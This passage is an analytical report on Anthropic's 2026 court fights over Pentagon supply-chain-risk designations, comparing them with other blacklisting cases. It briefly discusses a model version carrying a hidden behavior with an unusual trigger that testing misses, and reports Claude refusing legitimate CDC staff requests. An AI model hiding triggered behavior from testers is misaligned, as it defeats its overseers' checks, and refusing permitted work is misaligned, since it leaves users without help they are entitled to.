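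Lin did not accept that the errors were harmless. The government had argued that Hegseth would have done the same thing regardless, but she answered that better information might have changed his mind.

### The memo and the evidence

Lin also held that the designation was arbitrary and capricious. Michael's memo contained the Department's whole analysis, and the memo's main claims did not match the evidence.

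**Remote access.** Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, swore that the company cannot access a model after delivering it. Claude runs on systems controlled by the government or its contractors and does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Department then tests and approves.

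The government submitted nothing to contradict him. Michael repeated his warning in a sworn statement on March 17 but left it out of his next one, a week later. By the summer the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern", although it had been the main danger cited in the memo.

It remained possible that Anthropic would hide something in a new version. Testing cannot rule this out, because testers see only the responses to the prompts they try, and a harmful response might need an unusual trigger. The Department could have made that argument with evidence, but it offered none that its tests were inadequate. It tests each version on prompts resembling its own work and decides when to deploy it. An audit of its existing Claude models produced no reported sign of tampering. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other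 "black box" AI model, so the argument applied equally to the suppliers the Department preferred.

In their briefs, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), though the memo did not rely on it. The incident was the only actual failure the government could cite, and it does show that a safeguard can block legitimate work.

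But the CDC was using the commercial model, whose safeguards can intervene when they detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful. Anthropic had worked with the CDC to solve the problem, and nothing in the record suggests the agency was dissatisfied. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see those scores, and the monitor cannot change what the model does. Claude Gov could still refuse a request because of its training, but the Department can look for such refusals before it deploys a model.

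**Trust.** Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in military operations. He was referring to the proposal that officials call for an exception to a restriction, and Lin found no evidence that the company wanted any wider role. Michael's claim that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in one operation came from a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software supplier. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

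The phone call would have been a poor arrangement for an army, and the Department had good reason to refuse it. But it is weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly interfere, because a company planning sabotage would not need to ask for a veto. Lin found that without these points, the government's distrust rested mainly on the company's public criticism.

The lawyers tried to add an internal note in which Amodei accused the Department of lying. The Information, a technology news site, published it on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation. Lin found no sign that the Department had known of the note when it decided.

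### Was the stated reason the real one?

Lin concluded that the Department's reasons appeared to be a pretext. Officials wrote the memo on March 2, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, which he signed on March 3. The only earlier document offered in support was a supplier's background report dated February 26, two days after the ultimatum, and it contained no evidence of the risks Michael described. In the census case, the Supreme Court had allowed judges to look for this kind of mismatch between an official explanation and the events around it.

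Because the judge had found signs of bad faith, she also considered an email outside the administrative record. On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was using to find weaknesses in important software.

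Some of this behavior has an innocent explanation. An official might consider a supplier dangerous only while it insists on certain terms, and keep negotiating in the hope that it will drop them. A product can also be both essential and unreliable, which could explain Hegseth's contradictory threats. But this explanation assumes that a contract could remove the danger. A contract would not stop a supplier from secretly tampering with its product, so officials who feared that would have had little reason to sign a new one.

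### What the government won, and the remedy

The government won on one constitutional claim. Anthropic argued that the President had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, but Lin found that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The President's order was still unlawful as retaliation.

Some or all of the claims also failed against several agencies. The Social Security Administration, the National Endowment for the Arts, the Federal Reserve Board and the Executive Office of the President had taken no part. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, had taken only preliminary steps, so Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that they had imposed an unauthorized sanction, but she held them responsible for violating the company's free speech and due process rights.

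Lin declared the government's actions unlawful, permanently barred the agencies from carrying them out and vacated the Section 3252 designation. The government had asked her to leave the designation in place while officials corrected it, as the D.C. Circuit had done for Hesai. She refused because that court had found only procedural errors in Hesai's case, whereas Anthropic did not meet the legal definition. The government had also shown no harm from five months under the earlier injunction. She denied its request for a seven-day pause.

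The Department can still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Its other designation of the company, under Section 4713, was not before Lin and remained in effect. In early September, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

### If officials had said less

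If Trump and Hegseth had posted nothing and the Department had sent Anthropic only the Section 3252 letter, the court would have had no ban on contractors' dealings to rule on, because that ban existed only in Hegseth's post. Most of the case against the civilian agencies would also have been missing, since they were obeying Trump's order. The pretext finding would have been much weaker without a public command that came before the analysis.

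Part of the free speech claim would remain. Michael's internal memo cited the company's statements to the press, and a court would still see it once the government filed its record. A more careful official would have written only about the contract terms, leaving Anthropic with the ultimatum as its main evidence of motive, and the ultimatum points to the contract dispute.

The due process ruling would probably survive. An American company would still have lost the right to compete for certain contracts without being shown the evidence, though a letter that few people knew about would cause less stigma. But as in Ralls's case, the Department could then provide the missing procedure and reach the same decision.

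The two rulings on Section 3252 itself depend least on the posts. Even without them, the Department would still have needed a reason to expect sabotage, and it would still have been wrong about remote access. Next time, it could avoid those factual mistakes by consulting its own engineers and writing a longer memo about hidden changes to future models. Whether that would be enough depends on how much evidence of hostile intent an appeals court requires.

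The Department would find it harder to explain why a lesser measure would not be enough, since it could stop buying Claude. Its lawyers replied that doing so would not keep Anthropic out of other companies' military contracts. Lin pointed to the ordinary rules on excluded contractors, which also restrict subcontracts. But the rule she quoted applies only to subcontracts above $45,000 and exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, so it might not cover some uses of Claude. The Department could use that gap to make a stronger case, provided it considered the alternatives before deciding.

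If a higher court upheld only the procedural rulings, Anthropic could lose much of the remedy. Lin vacated the designation because the company did not meet the statutory definition. Without that ruling, a court might follow the Hesai approach and leave the designation in force while the Department corrected its procedure.

### The appeal to the Ninth Circuit

The government's April 2 appeal, reported in Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026), concerns only the March injunction. On April 27 the Ninth Circuit paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had decided the parallel case, and told the government to file, within 21 days of that decision, a motion on how to proceed.

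The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation on September 25, and on October 13 Anthropic asked for en banc rehearing by all the court's active judges. It is unclear whether the Washington case counts as resolved while that request is pending. The Ninth Circuit appeal was still open in October.

An appeal against a preliminary injunction usually becomes moot once the trial judge issues a final judgment, so the government would need a separate appeal to overturn the August ruling. It had 60 days to file one, until October 26. A summary of the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, updated a week before that deadline, lists no such appeal.

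## Anthropic in Washington: the parallel designation upheld

Judge Lin could not review the Department's other designation of Anthropic, because Congress assigned every challenge under Section 4713 to the D.C. Circuit. That court refused to suspend the designation in April 2026 and upheld it in September by two votes to one. The majority read the law to cover even a supplier that limits its product openly and for good reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for saboteurs. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

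### What Section 4713 requires

Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which Congress passed in December 2018, a year after it banned Kaspersky's software. It lets an agency head bar a supplier from the agency's information technology contracts and from subcontracts on the agency's work. It does not cover work that the agency's contractors do for other customers.

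An exclusion must be intended to reduce "supply chain risk". As the D.C. Circuit explained in its September opinion, the law defines this as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product at some stage from design to retirement. The interference must also be of a kind that would "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function or use.

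The agency head must find in writing that the action is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is available, and must state which kinds of contract action the finding permits. The agency must normally give the company notice and a chance to reply first, unless an urgent security interest requires immediate action.

Every challenge goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, so no trial judge gathers evidence, and the appeals judges work mainly from the agency's own file. No other appeals court can interpret Section 4713 differently, and such disagreements are the usual reason the Supreme Court takes up a statute.

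Hegseth used the urgent exception. His notice reached Anthropic by email on March 4, and two days later the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive the determination itself until March 19, ten days after it went to court. Michael's four-page memo, the factual basis for the decision, arrived the same day.

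### The stay refused in April

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on March 11 to suspend the designation while the case was pending. The request went to Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by President Trump, and to Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush. They denied it on April 8, six days after Lin's injunction against the other designation took effect.

The D.C. Circuit based its order on the balance of harms. According to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, the extent of Anthropic's losses was "not fully clear". The judges considered the risk contained because it fell on a single company, and they gave more weight to the danger of "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Department obtains AI during an active military conflict.

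Lin's injunction makes the first half of that comparison easier to defend. It had already blocked Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and Trump's order to the civilian agencies, so the remaining designation threatened mainly Anthropic's defense work. The other half is weaker. Under a stay, the Department could still have stopped using Claude, ended its own contracts and hired another supplier. For a few months, it would have lost only the power to keep Claude out of its contractors' military work. Hegseth had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months anyway.

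The order did not settle whether the designation was lawful. The judges described the questions as "novel and difficult", according to the law firm Jones Walker, and granted Anthropic's alternative request for a fast schedule. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* objected to treating the order as an endorsement of Hegseth's actions.

For the moment, one designation was blocked and the other was in force, although the same official had issued both on the same day. Reddy, Talati and Andrews (2026), in *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by D.C. Circuit*, warned their law firm's clients about the tension between the two rulings. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told reporters that the situation created "substantial business uncertainty".

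### From the hearing to the ruling

The same three judges heard argument on May 19. An Associated Press report in Newsday described the panel as divided and quoted Henderson calling the designation "just a spectacular overreach" by the Department. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* predicted that the company would win.

Two days later the judges asked both sides for further briefs. On June 3, the day before those were due, Hegseth refused Anthropic's request to reconsider. The company then filed a second petition, this one challenging the refusal. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) described it as protective, meaning that it guarded against a ruling that Anthropic had challenged the wrong decision. The court joined the two petitions and called for another round of briefs, which Henderson thought unnecessary.

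Trade associations, former judges, retired officers, civil liberties groups and employees of rival AI companies filed briefs for Anthropic. Only one outside brief supported the government. According to the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that brief argued that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger an operation even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. The majority adopted much the same position on September 25.

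### "Manipulate" and "deny"

Michael's memo described Anthropic as a "hostile party", but the majority upheld the designation without finding any hostility. Katsas, joined by Rao, gave the two key verbs their dictionary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), "manipulate" meant "skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" meant "decline to grant or allow". On that reading, Anthropic fit the definition because it controls how Claude works and declines to allow certain uses.

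The majority assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the central sentence: the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

The text gives this reading some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. It also wrote "any person", where the older Section 3252 uses "adversary". The reading makes practical sense too, because a commander whose software will not carry out a lawful order has the same problem whatever the supplier's reasons.

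The definition now covers too many suppliers. Every software company skillfully controls the design of its own product, and nearly all forbid some uses. A program that locks when the customer's license expires would qualify. The definition also uses "manipulate" twice, so if the word only means "control", the law covers anyone who controls a product's design in order to control its function, which describes ordinary product design.

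An agency would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security. For most software licenses, that question would never come up. But judges defer most to agencies on this finding, so under the majority's reading a supplier's main protection is the deciding official's good sense.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson dissented only on the definition. She applied an old rule of interpretation that a word takes its meaning from the words around it. In a law against those who "forge, counterfeit or otherwise alter" checks, for instance, nobody would think that "alter" covers a bank clerk who corrects a misspelled name with the customer's permission. In Section 4713, "manipulate" ends a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In a passage that CCIA quotes, she concluded that "manipulate" refers to "intentionally subversive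 acts, carried out through deceptive means".

The weakest example in her list is "extract data", which does not mention malice. It still fits her reading well enough, because someone who extracts data from a military system in a way that counts as a security risk is unlikely to have permission.

She found the same purpose in the Act's legislative history, which in her account showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" in the supply chain. Anthropic had argued something similar when it asked for the stay, saying that the law was meant for "[h]ostile nation states and other bad actors". The Act's timing fits this reading, since Congress was then occupied with Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE.

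Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with her and criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words about the threat were available. He concedes that such material cannot settle a statute's meaning. Laws often reach further than the problem that prompted them. In the first TikTok case, Judge Nichols enforced a broadly worded exception even though the lawmakers who wrote it had been thinking of compact discs. Her argument from the list is therefore stronger than her argument from the history.

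She objected mainly to the result of the majority's reading. Under that reading, she wrote, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce its license terms presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation because it has announced in advance what it will do, so its openness would count against it. She thought Congress had not meant to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. Whoever replaced Anthropic, she wrote, would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ...".

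An agency that knows about a restriction can refuse the contract, plan around the gap or use a second supplier. It cannot do any of this about a hidden flaw, which is a good reason for an exceptional power to exclude suppliers who might hide one. The majority's best reply is that the Department can decline to buy Claude, but another company could still build Claude into a system it sells to the military, perhaps without the commander who uses the system knowing what Claude will refuse to do.

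### The evidence the majority found ample

Once the majority had decided that the designation did not require a bad motive, the Department only had to show a reasonable basis for fearing that Claude might not do what the military wanted. The judges gave the Department "more deference" because the question called for an assessment of national security, and they found "ample support" for its conclusion.

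Much of the support came from Anthropic's own account of how it makes Claude. The company has blocked the model from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a "constitution", a set of principles the model is supposed to follow. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told the court that these principles include avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. A model trained to respect privacy might well refuse to help with some surveillance that the government considers lawful.

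Anthropic answered that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in a model it has delivered. The judges accepted this but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Department could not keep using AI systems "trapped in amber".

The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. It relied as well on a dispute about a military operation abroad. Michael had written that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation, and that this "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. But according to press reports that Anthropic itself had placed in the record, it had raised concerns with Palantir, a data company that works for the military, about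 the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

This evidence shows that Claude sometimes refuses requests and that Anthropic cares how the military uses it. It is weaker evidence about the two uses in dispute because, for the government's version of Claude, the limits on those uses existed only in the contract. For Claude to fail in the field, Anthropic would have to train a later version to refuse such work, and the Department's own tests would have to miss the change. Under a deferential standard, a plausible forecast of such a failure can be enough to uphold the designation, and it is much easier to defend than a forecast of sabotage.

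The ruling on alternatives is harder to accept. Hegseth had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The majority said he had sought "a clean break" to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. But a narrower measure nearly always takes more inquiry than a total ban. If avoiding that inquiry is reason enough to reject narrower measures, the requirement will seldom restrain anyone. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar argument from the FCC in Huawei's case, "if just barely", but the law the FCC was acting under did not require it to look for a less intrusive measure.

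### Notice after the exclusion

Anthropic argued that there had been no emergency and that Hegseth should have heard from the company before deciding. The majority did not need to decide whether he had used the exception properly, because it held that any error was harmless. The Department sent its materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reverse his decision. The company had "already mounted a failed challenge", so it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. On the constitutional claim, the judges held that the need to move quickly justified hearing from Anthropic only after the exclusion.

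Anthropic was able to answer the actual reasons for its designation, which Hesai could not do before its second listing. But the refusal that made the error harmless came fifteen days after the court heard oral argument. By then Hegseth had publicly called his decision final and was defending it in two courts, so he was unlikely to be persuaded. The law requires notice before a decision because an official is more likely to listen before committing to it. If a later refusal always cures the failure to give notice, an agency can skip the first hearing without consequence.

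### Refusing a contract term

Anthropic also claimed that the designation was retaliation for its speech. The majority agreed that the company's public advocacy on AI safety was protected and that the exclusion was serious enough to count as punishment, but it rejected the claim because it found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. In the majority's view, officials acted because Anthropic refused a contract term they considered essential, and the First Amendment does not require an agency to keep a contractor on terms the agency considers dangerous.

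Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason magazine reprinted. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department had responded in July 2025 with an agreement worth up to $200 million. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only after the talks failed. This is good evidence that the Department was not punishing advocacy, since it had plenty of earlier opportunities to do so.

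Katsas then considered Hegseth's post of February 27, which attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". He wrote that such language "seldom provides a sound basis for judging the lawfulness of federal executive action." He also found that the post was mainly about the contract, because Hegseth had demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose and complained of a supplier's "veto power" over operations.

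The post can be read that way. Michael's memo is harder to read that way, because he listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. An official concerned only with the contract would have had no need to mention the press. Henderson did not reach the question, because she thought the statute already decided the case.

Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Department. The ruling does not allow officials to punish a company for talking to reporters. But a company that refuses a term and publicly explains why will find it difficult to prove whether the refusal or the explanation provoked the government.

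### Where the two courts conflict

The two courts reached opposite results on the same memo and many of the same events, partly because they applied different statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic fell outside Section 3252, which requires an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system. The majority was applying a wider statute, so both rulings could be correct. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the two definitions would mean nearly the same thing and both designations would probably fail.

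The difference between the statutes also explains part of the courts' disagreement about the evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Lin was looking for a reason to expect sabotage, called the Department's record "slim". The D.C. Circuit needed only a reason to expect that Claude might refuse a task, so the same record could be sufficient there.

The judges, however, weighed some of the evidence differently. Lin discounted the refusals at the CDC, where staff had used the commercial model, but the D.C. Circuit presumably included them among the refusals it counted. She also gave little weight to the secondhand remark about the overseas operation, whereas the D.C. Circuit thought the episode left the Department uncertain about Claude.

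Michael's memo had not relied on the CDC incident, and under the Chenery rule the government's lawyers could not add it afterwards. But Hegseth's refusal in June to reconsider may matter here, because it gave him an opportunity to state further reasons and was under review in Washington, whereas Lin was reviewing the original decision.

Lin found no urgency, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Department had to move quickly. Their disagreement has little to do with the wording of either statute. The order giving staff 180 days to remove the software is hard to reconcile with an emergency that left no time to send Anthropic a four-page memo. The military was relying on Claude, so some caution about removing it suddenly is reasonable, but officials could have heard the company's reply during those months without delaying the removal.

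The two courts also disagree about motive, only partly because they applied different legal tests. Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit's test required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to the civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. A dispute over a military contract does not explain those measures, but it is a much better explanation for excluding Anthropic from the Department's own systems.

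The two rulings can mostly be reconciled if officials dropped Claude because of the contract and went after the rest of Anthropic's business out of anger. They still conflict in part, because Lin also found that the Section 3252 designation was retaliation. Hegseth can hardly have had a different motive for the other designation, which he signed the same day and based on the same memo.

Neither court binds the other, so both rulings stand for now. Since Section 4713 covers the Department's contracts and their subcontracts, Lin's judgment mainly helps Anthropic with civilian agencies and with contractors' business outside the Department.

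### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked either the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Courts seldom rehear cases en banc. A majority of the active judges must vote to do so, usually because the panel departed from precedent or the question is exceptionally important. Anthropic claims that both grounds apply.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out the four arguments in the petition. In one, Anthropic argues that the majority's reading of the statute gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Henderson makes the same point, and it is the question most likely to interest the other judges, since no other appeals court can correct the reading.

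The argument about statutory notice is narrower. Anthropic says that Hegseth invoked urgency in "a single conclusory sentence" and that the majority was wrong to treat the missing hearing as harmless. If the full court agreed, it might only tell the Department to repeat its procedure.

On due process, Anthropic relies on the cases about terrorist designations, which the D.C. Circuit had applied to Hesai in August. It complains in its petition that an American company with a long record of government work now gets less protection "than purported foreign terrorist organizations". The comparison is effective and awkward for the majority, because five weeks earlier a different panel of the same court had refused to excuse the Pentagon for listing a Chinese company without warning. The government can reply that it was excluding a product already in use on military systems, which may justify acting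 faster than a listing does.

The fourth argument is that the Department's own words prove retaliation, as Lin had found. Full courts do not often take a case to reconsider a panel's view of the facts, so this argument probably helps more by showing that the case is unusual than it would on its own. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarized the company's overall warning that American firms risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

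The court had not acted on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch. That is a small sample, and because the full court had already agreed to hear all three, the cases are better evidence of how a rehearing would end than of whether the court will grant one. Granting a rehearing would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment under the court's rules. The exclusion would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it, which the panel refused to do in April.

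## What separates the companies that won from those that lost

Anthropic's two cases had opposite results even though the Department justified both designations with the same four-page memo. The table compares them with the other cases in which a court has ruled, and with AMEC's, which ended when the Pentagon delisted the company. It omits suits still awaiting a first ruling, such as DJI's challenge to the FCC's Covered List.

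| Case | Instrument and who used it | Record | Main claim | Result and court | Position since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, 2021 | Section 1237 list, Pentagon | Two-page memo | Law did not cover it; evidence too weak | Won injunction, trial judge | Delisted by settlement; not on the 2026 list |
| Luokung, 2021 | Section 1237 list, Pentagon | Memo with five pieces of evidence | Law did not cover it; evidence too weak | Won injunction, trial judge | Free of the ban since June 2021; not on the 2026 list |
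| AMEC, 2024 | Section 1260H list, Pentagon | No court examined it | Challenge to the listing | No ruling | Delisted December 2024; not on the 2026 list |
| Hesai, 2024–26 | Section 1260H list, Pentagon | File with four grounds | Pentagon misread the law and gave no notice | Lost before trial judge; won on due process in D.C. Circuit | Still listed |
| DJI, 2024–26 | Section 1260H list, Pentagon | Report with four grounds, key section secret | Evidence too weak; no notice | Lost before trial judge; D.C. Circuit reversed in part | Still listed; case back with trial judge |
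| WuXi AppTec, 2026 | Section 1260H list, Pentagon | 23-page report, nothing secret | Officials misread their sources | Won injunction, trial judge | Delisted November 2026 |
| Kaspersky, 2018 | Homeland Security directive, then act of Congress | Published reasons and replies to the company; hearings | Unfair decision; punishment without trial | Lost, trial judge and D.C. Circuit | Federal ban remains; sales ban added in 2024 |
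| Huawei, 2020 | Purchasing ban, Congress | Statute | Punishment without trial | Lost, trial judge | On the Pentagon's 2026 list |
| Huawei, 2021 | Subsidy rule, FCC | Long order answering written comments | FCC lacked the power; poor reasoning | Lost, Fifth Circuit | On the Pentagon's 2026 list |
| China Telecom, Pacific Networks and ComNet, China Unicom, 2022–24 | License revocations, FCC | Long orders after written exchanges | Mainly unfair procedure and excessive remedy | Lost, D.C. and Ninth Circuits | Licenses revoked |
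| Hikvision and Dahua, 2024 | Covered List, FCC and Congress | Statutes and an FCC order | Listing invalid; ban too broad | Lost on listing, won on scope, D.C. Circuit | Still on the Covered List |
| TikTok and its creators, 2020 | Emergency powers, Commerce Department | 25-page memo | Law exempts communications | Won injunctions, two trial judges | Biden revoked the order in 2021 |
| WeChat users, 2020 | Emergency powers, Commerce Department | Little evidence that a full ban would help | Free speech | Won injunction, trial judge | Biden revoked the order in 2021 |
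| TikTok, 2025 | Act of Congress | Committee report and hearings; secret evidence unused | Free speech | Lost, D.C. Circuit and Supreme Court | Ban not enforced; American app sold in 2026 |
| Anthropic, San Francisco, 2026 | Section 3252, Secretary of War | Four-page memo | Retaliation; law did not cover it | Won final judgment, trial judge | Designation vacated |
| Anthropic, Washington, 2026 | Section 4713, Secretary of War | Same memo, plus refusal to reconsider | Law did not cover it; no notice; retaliation | Lost 2–1, D.C. Circuit | Still excluded; has asked for rehearing |

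### The written record

The length of the government's written reasons doesn't reliably predict whether it wins. The government lost with a two-page memo on Xiaomi, and the FCC won with 62 pages on Pacific Networks. But Commerce lost with 25 pages on TikTok in 2020 and the Pentagon lost with 23 on WuXi AppTec, while four pages on Anthropic were enough in Washington.

How officials prepared the file matters more than its length, which is why questioning the carriers helped the FCC so much. Companies that lost had often accepted the facts the government relied on. China Telecom did not deny that the Chinese state owned it, TikTok did not seriously dispute what data it collected, and Anthropic itself explained how it trains Claude to refuse some requests. They argued about what might happen as a result, and judges usually defer to the government on predictions.

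Xiaomi and WuXi AppTec could dispute the government's factual claims. A judge needs no knowledge of intelligence work to see that an award the government cited also went to a maker of chili sauce, or that officials misread a percentage. The usual argument for deference, that officials understand threats better than judges do, does not apply to mistakes like these.

Undisputed facts do not always decide a case, however. Nobody denied that Anthropic restricts Claude, but the company won in San Francisco because Judge Lin held that Section 3252 requires a reason to expect sabotage.

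### Facts or the meaning of the law

A company should do better when it disputes the meaning of a statute, because judges decide that for themselves. Xiaomi and Luokung won at least partly on this ground, as did TikTok in 2020. WuXi AppTec won on the facts alone. But Anthropic lost in Washington mainly on the meaning of one word, "manipulate".

A company can also win most of its legal arguments and still lose the case. Judge Friedman rejected three of the four grounds for listing DJI, but the Pentagon needed only one. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that WuXi AppTec had to show that all three grounds for its listing were probably unsound. Officials therefore have good reason to cite as many grounds as they can. In the June list, published in the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the Pentagon accuses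 DJI of having ties to three state bodies, receiving state assistance and being linked to an enterprise zone.

Other listings are much more vulnerable in court. In the notice, the Pentagon describes the internet company Tencent only as "indirectly affiliated with the PLA", and Quectel only as indirectly affiliated with the industry ministry. Boasberg has doubted that the statute covers indirect affiliation. If other judges agree, the Pentagon would need another basis for both listings.

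### Whether Congress had acted

No company that Congress named has escaped its restriction through the courts. TikTok's two cases are the best evidence that being named by Congress matters, because the app and the government's main fears were the same in both. TikTok won when the government relied on emergency powers and lost after Congress passed a law aimed at it.

This explanation is incomplete. The Chinese carriers lost even though Congress had not named them, and Hikvision and Dahua got their ban narrowed because the FCC had interpreted a term in the statute too broadly. A law that the courts uphold may also go unenforced, as the TikTok law did.

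In DJI's case about the Covered List, the FCC (2026) told the Ninth Circuit in March that Congress had given it no discretion to leave products off the list once the statutory conditions were met. If the judges accept this, DJI will gain little by criticizing the FCC's reasoning and would have to challenge the statutes or other agencies' findings instead.

### Secrecy, nationality and the kind of restriction

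Secret evidence has not yet decided any of these cases. The judges in China Telecom's case read the classified file but did not rely on it, and the Supreme Court did not consider the file on TikTok. DJI may be the first company to lose for classified reasons. The government had no secret file on either WuXi AppTec or Anthropic, and it lost to WuXi AppTec but won against Anthropic in Washington. Secret evidence may still have influenced judges more than their opinions show, because judges who have read an alarming file cannot be sure they have ignored it.

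All the state-controlled carriers lost, while the privately controlled companies Xiaomi, Luokung and WuXi AppTec won. But Kaspersky and ByteDance, which are also private, lost. American ownership did not help Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, which gave it less procedural protection than the Chinese company Hesai. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the court refused to call a complete lack of notice harmless if there was "any uncertainty at all" about its effect. A different panel excused the lack of advance notice to Anthropic.

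The government does best when it acts as a customer, because few people think a court should make an agency buy a product it distrusts. This fits the federal ban on Kaspersky, Anthropic's loss in Washington, and the San Francisco ruling, in which Lin let the Department stop buying Claude but blocked the measures that went further. WuXi AppTec is the exception. The direct legal effects of its listing were on federal contracts and funding, but the Pentagon still lost, partly because private customers were leaving.

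Xiaomi and Luokung both defeated bans on investment, but the same judge decided both cases under the same statute, so their wins cannot show whether judges in general are more skeptical of investment bans.

### Trial judges and appeals courts

Trial judges decided all six cases that companies or their users won outright, and five of those rulings were only preliminary injunctions. No appeals court has ended a restriction. The D.C. Circuit narrowed the ban on Hikvision's and Dahua's products. It also ruled partly for DJI and fully for Hesai on due process, but left both companies' Pentagon listings in force.

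Trial judges are not always friendlier to companies than appeals judges. They ruled against Kaspersky, Huawei, Hesai and DJI, and the appeals judges treated Hesai and DJI better than Friedman, the trial judge, had. Part of the apparent difference comes from the government's choices about which cases to continue. It settled with Xiaomi, let Luokung's listing lapse under a new order, and dropped its appeals in the TikTok and WeChat cases. In November 2026 it took WuXi AppTec off the list, citing the injunction, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026).

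In 2024 the government also avoided a ruling on Hesai's first listing by replacing it. The trade newsletter WTTL cited a Financial Times report that government lawyers had concluded they could not win. If the government abandons its weakest cases, the designations that reach appeals courts are stronger on average than those that trial judges see. Congress also sends challenges to FCC license revocations, the TikTok statute and Section 4713 exclusions straight to appeals courts, so no trial judge could rule on them.

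### How much judges defer

Most measurements of judicial deference cover the law in general rather than national security. Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* covers 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in opinions citing *Chevron*. The courts upheld 71 percent of them. Agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when the judges applied the *Chevron* test than when they did not.

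That gap may overstate the test's effect, because judges may be more willing to apply it when they already agree with the agency. The study also offers little evidence on how judges treat security findings, which usually concern facts and forecasts. It is still useful as a baseline. Agencies win most of these disputes over a statute's meaning, including those about routine matters, so a series of government wins in security cases is not by itself evidence of special deference.

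The end of *Chevron* in 2024 seems to have made little difference in these cases so far, although it should have made it harder for the government to win on the meaning of a statute. The FCC has since beaten China Unicom and the Department of War has beaten Anthropic, but each ruling drew a dissent.

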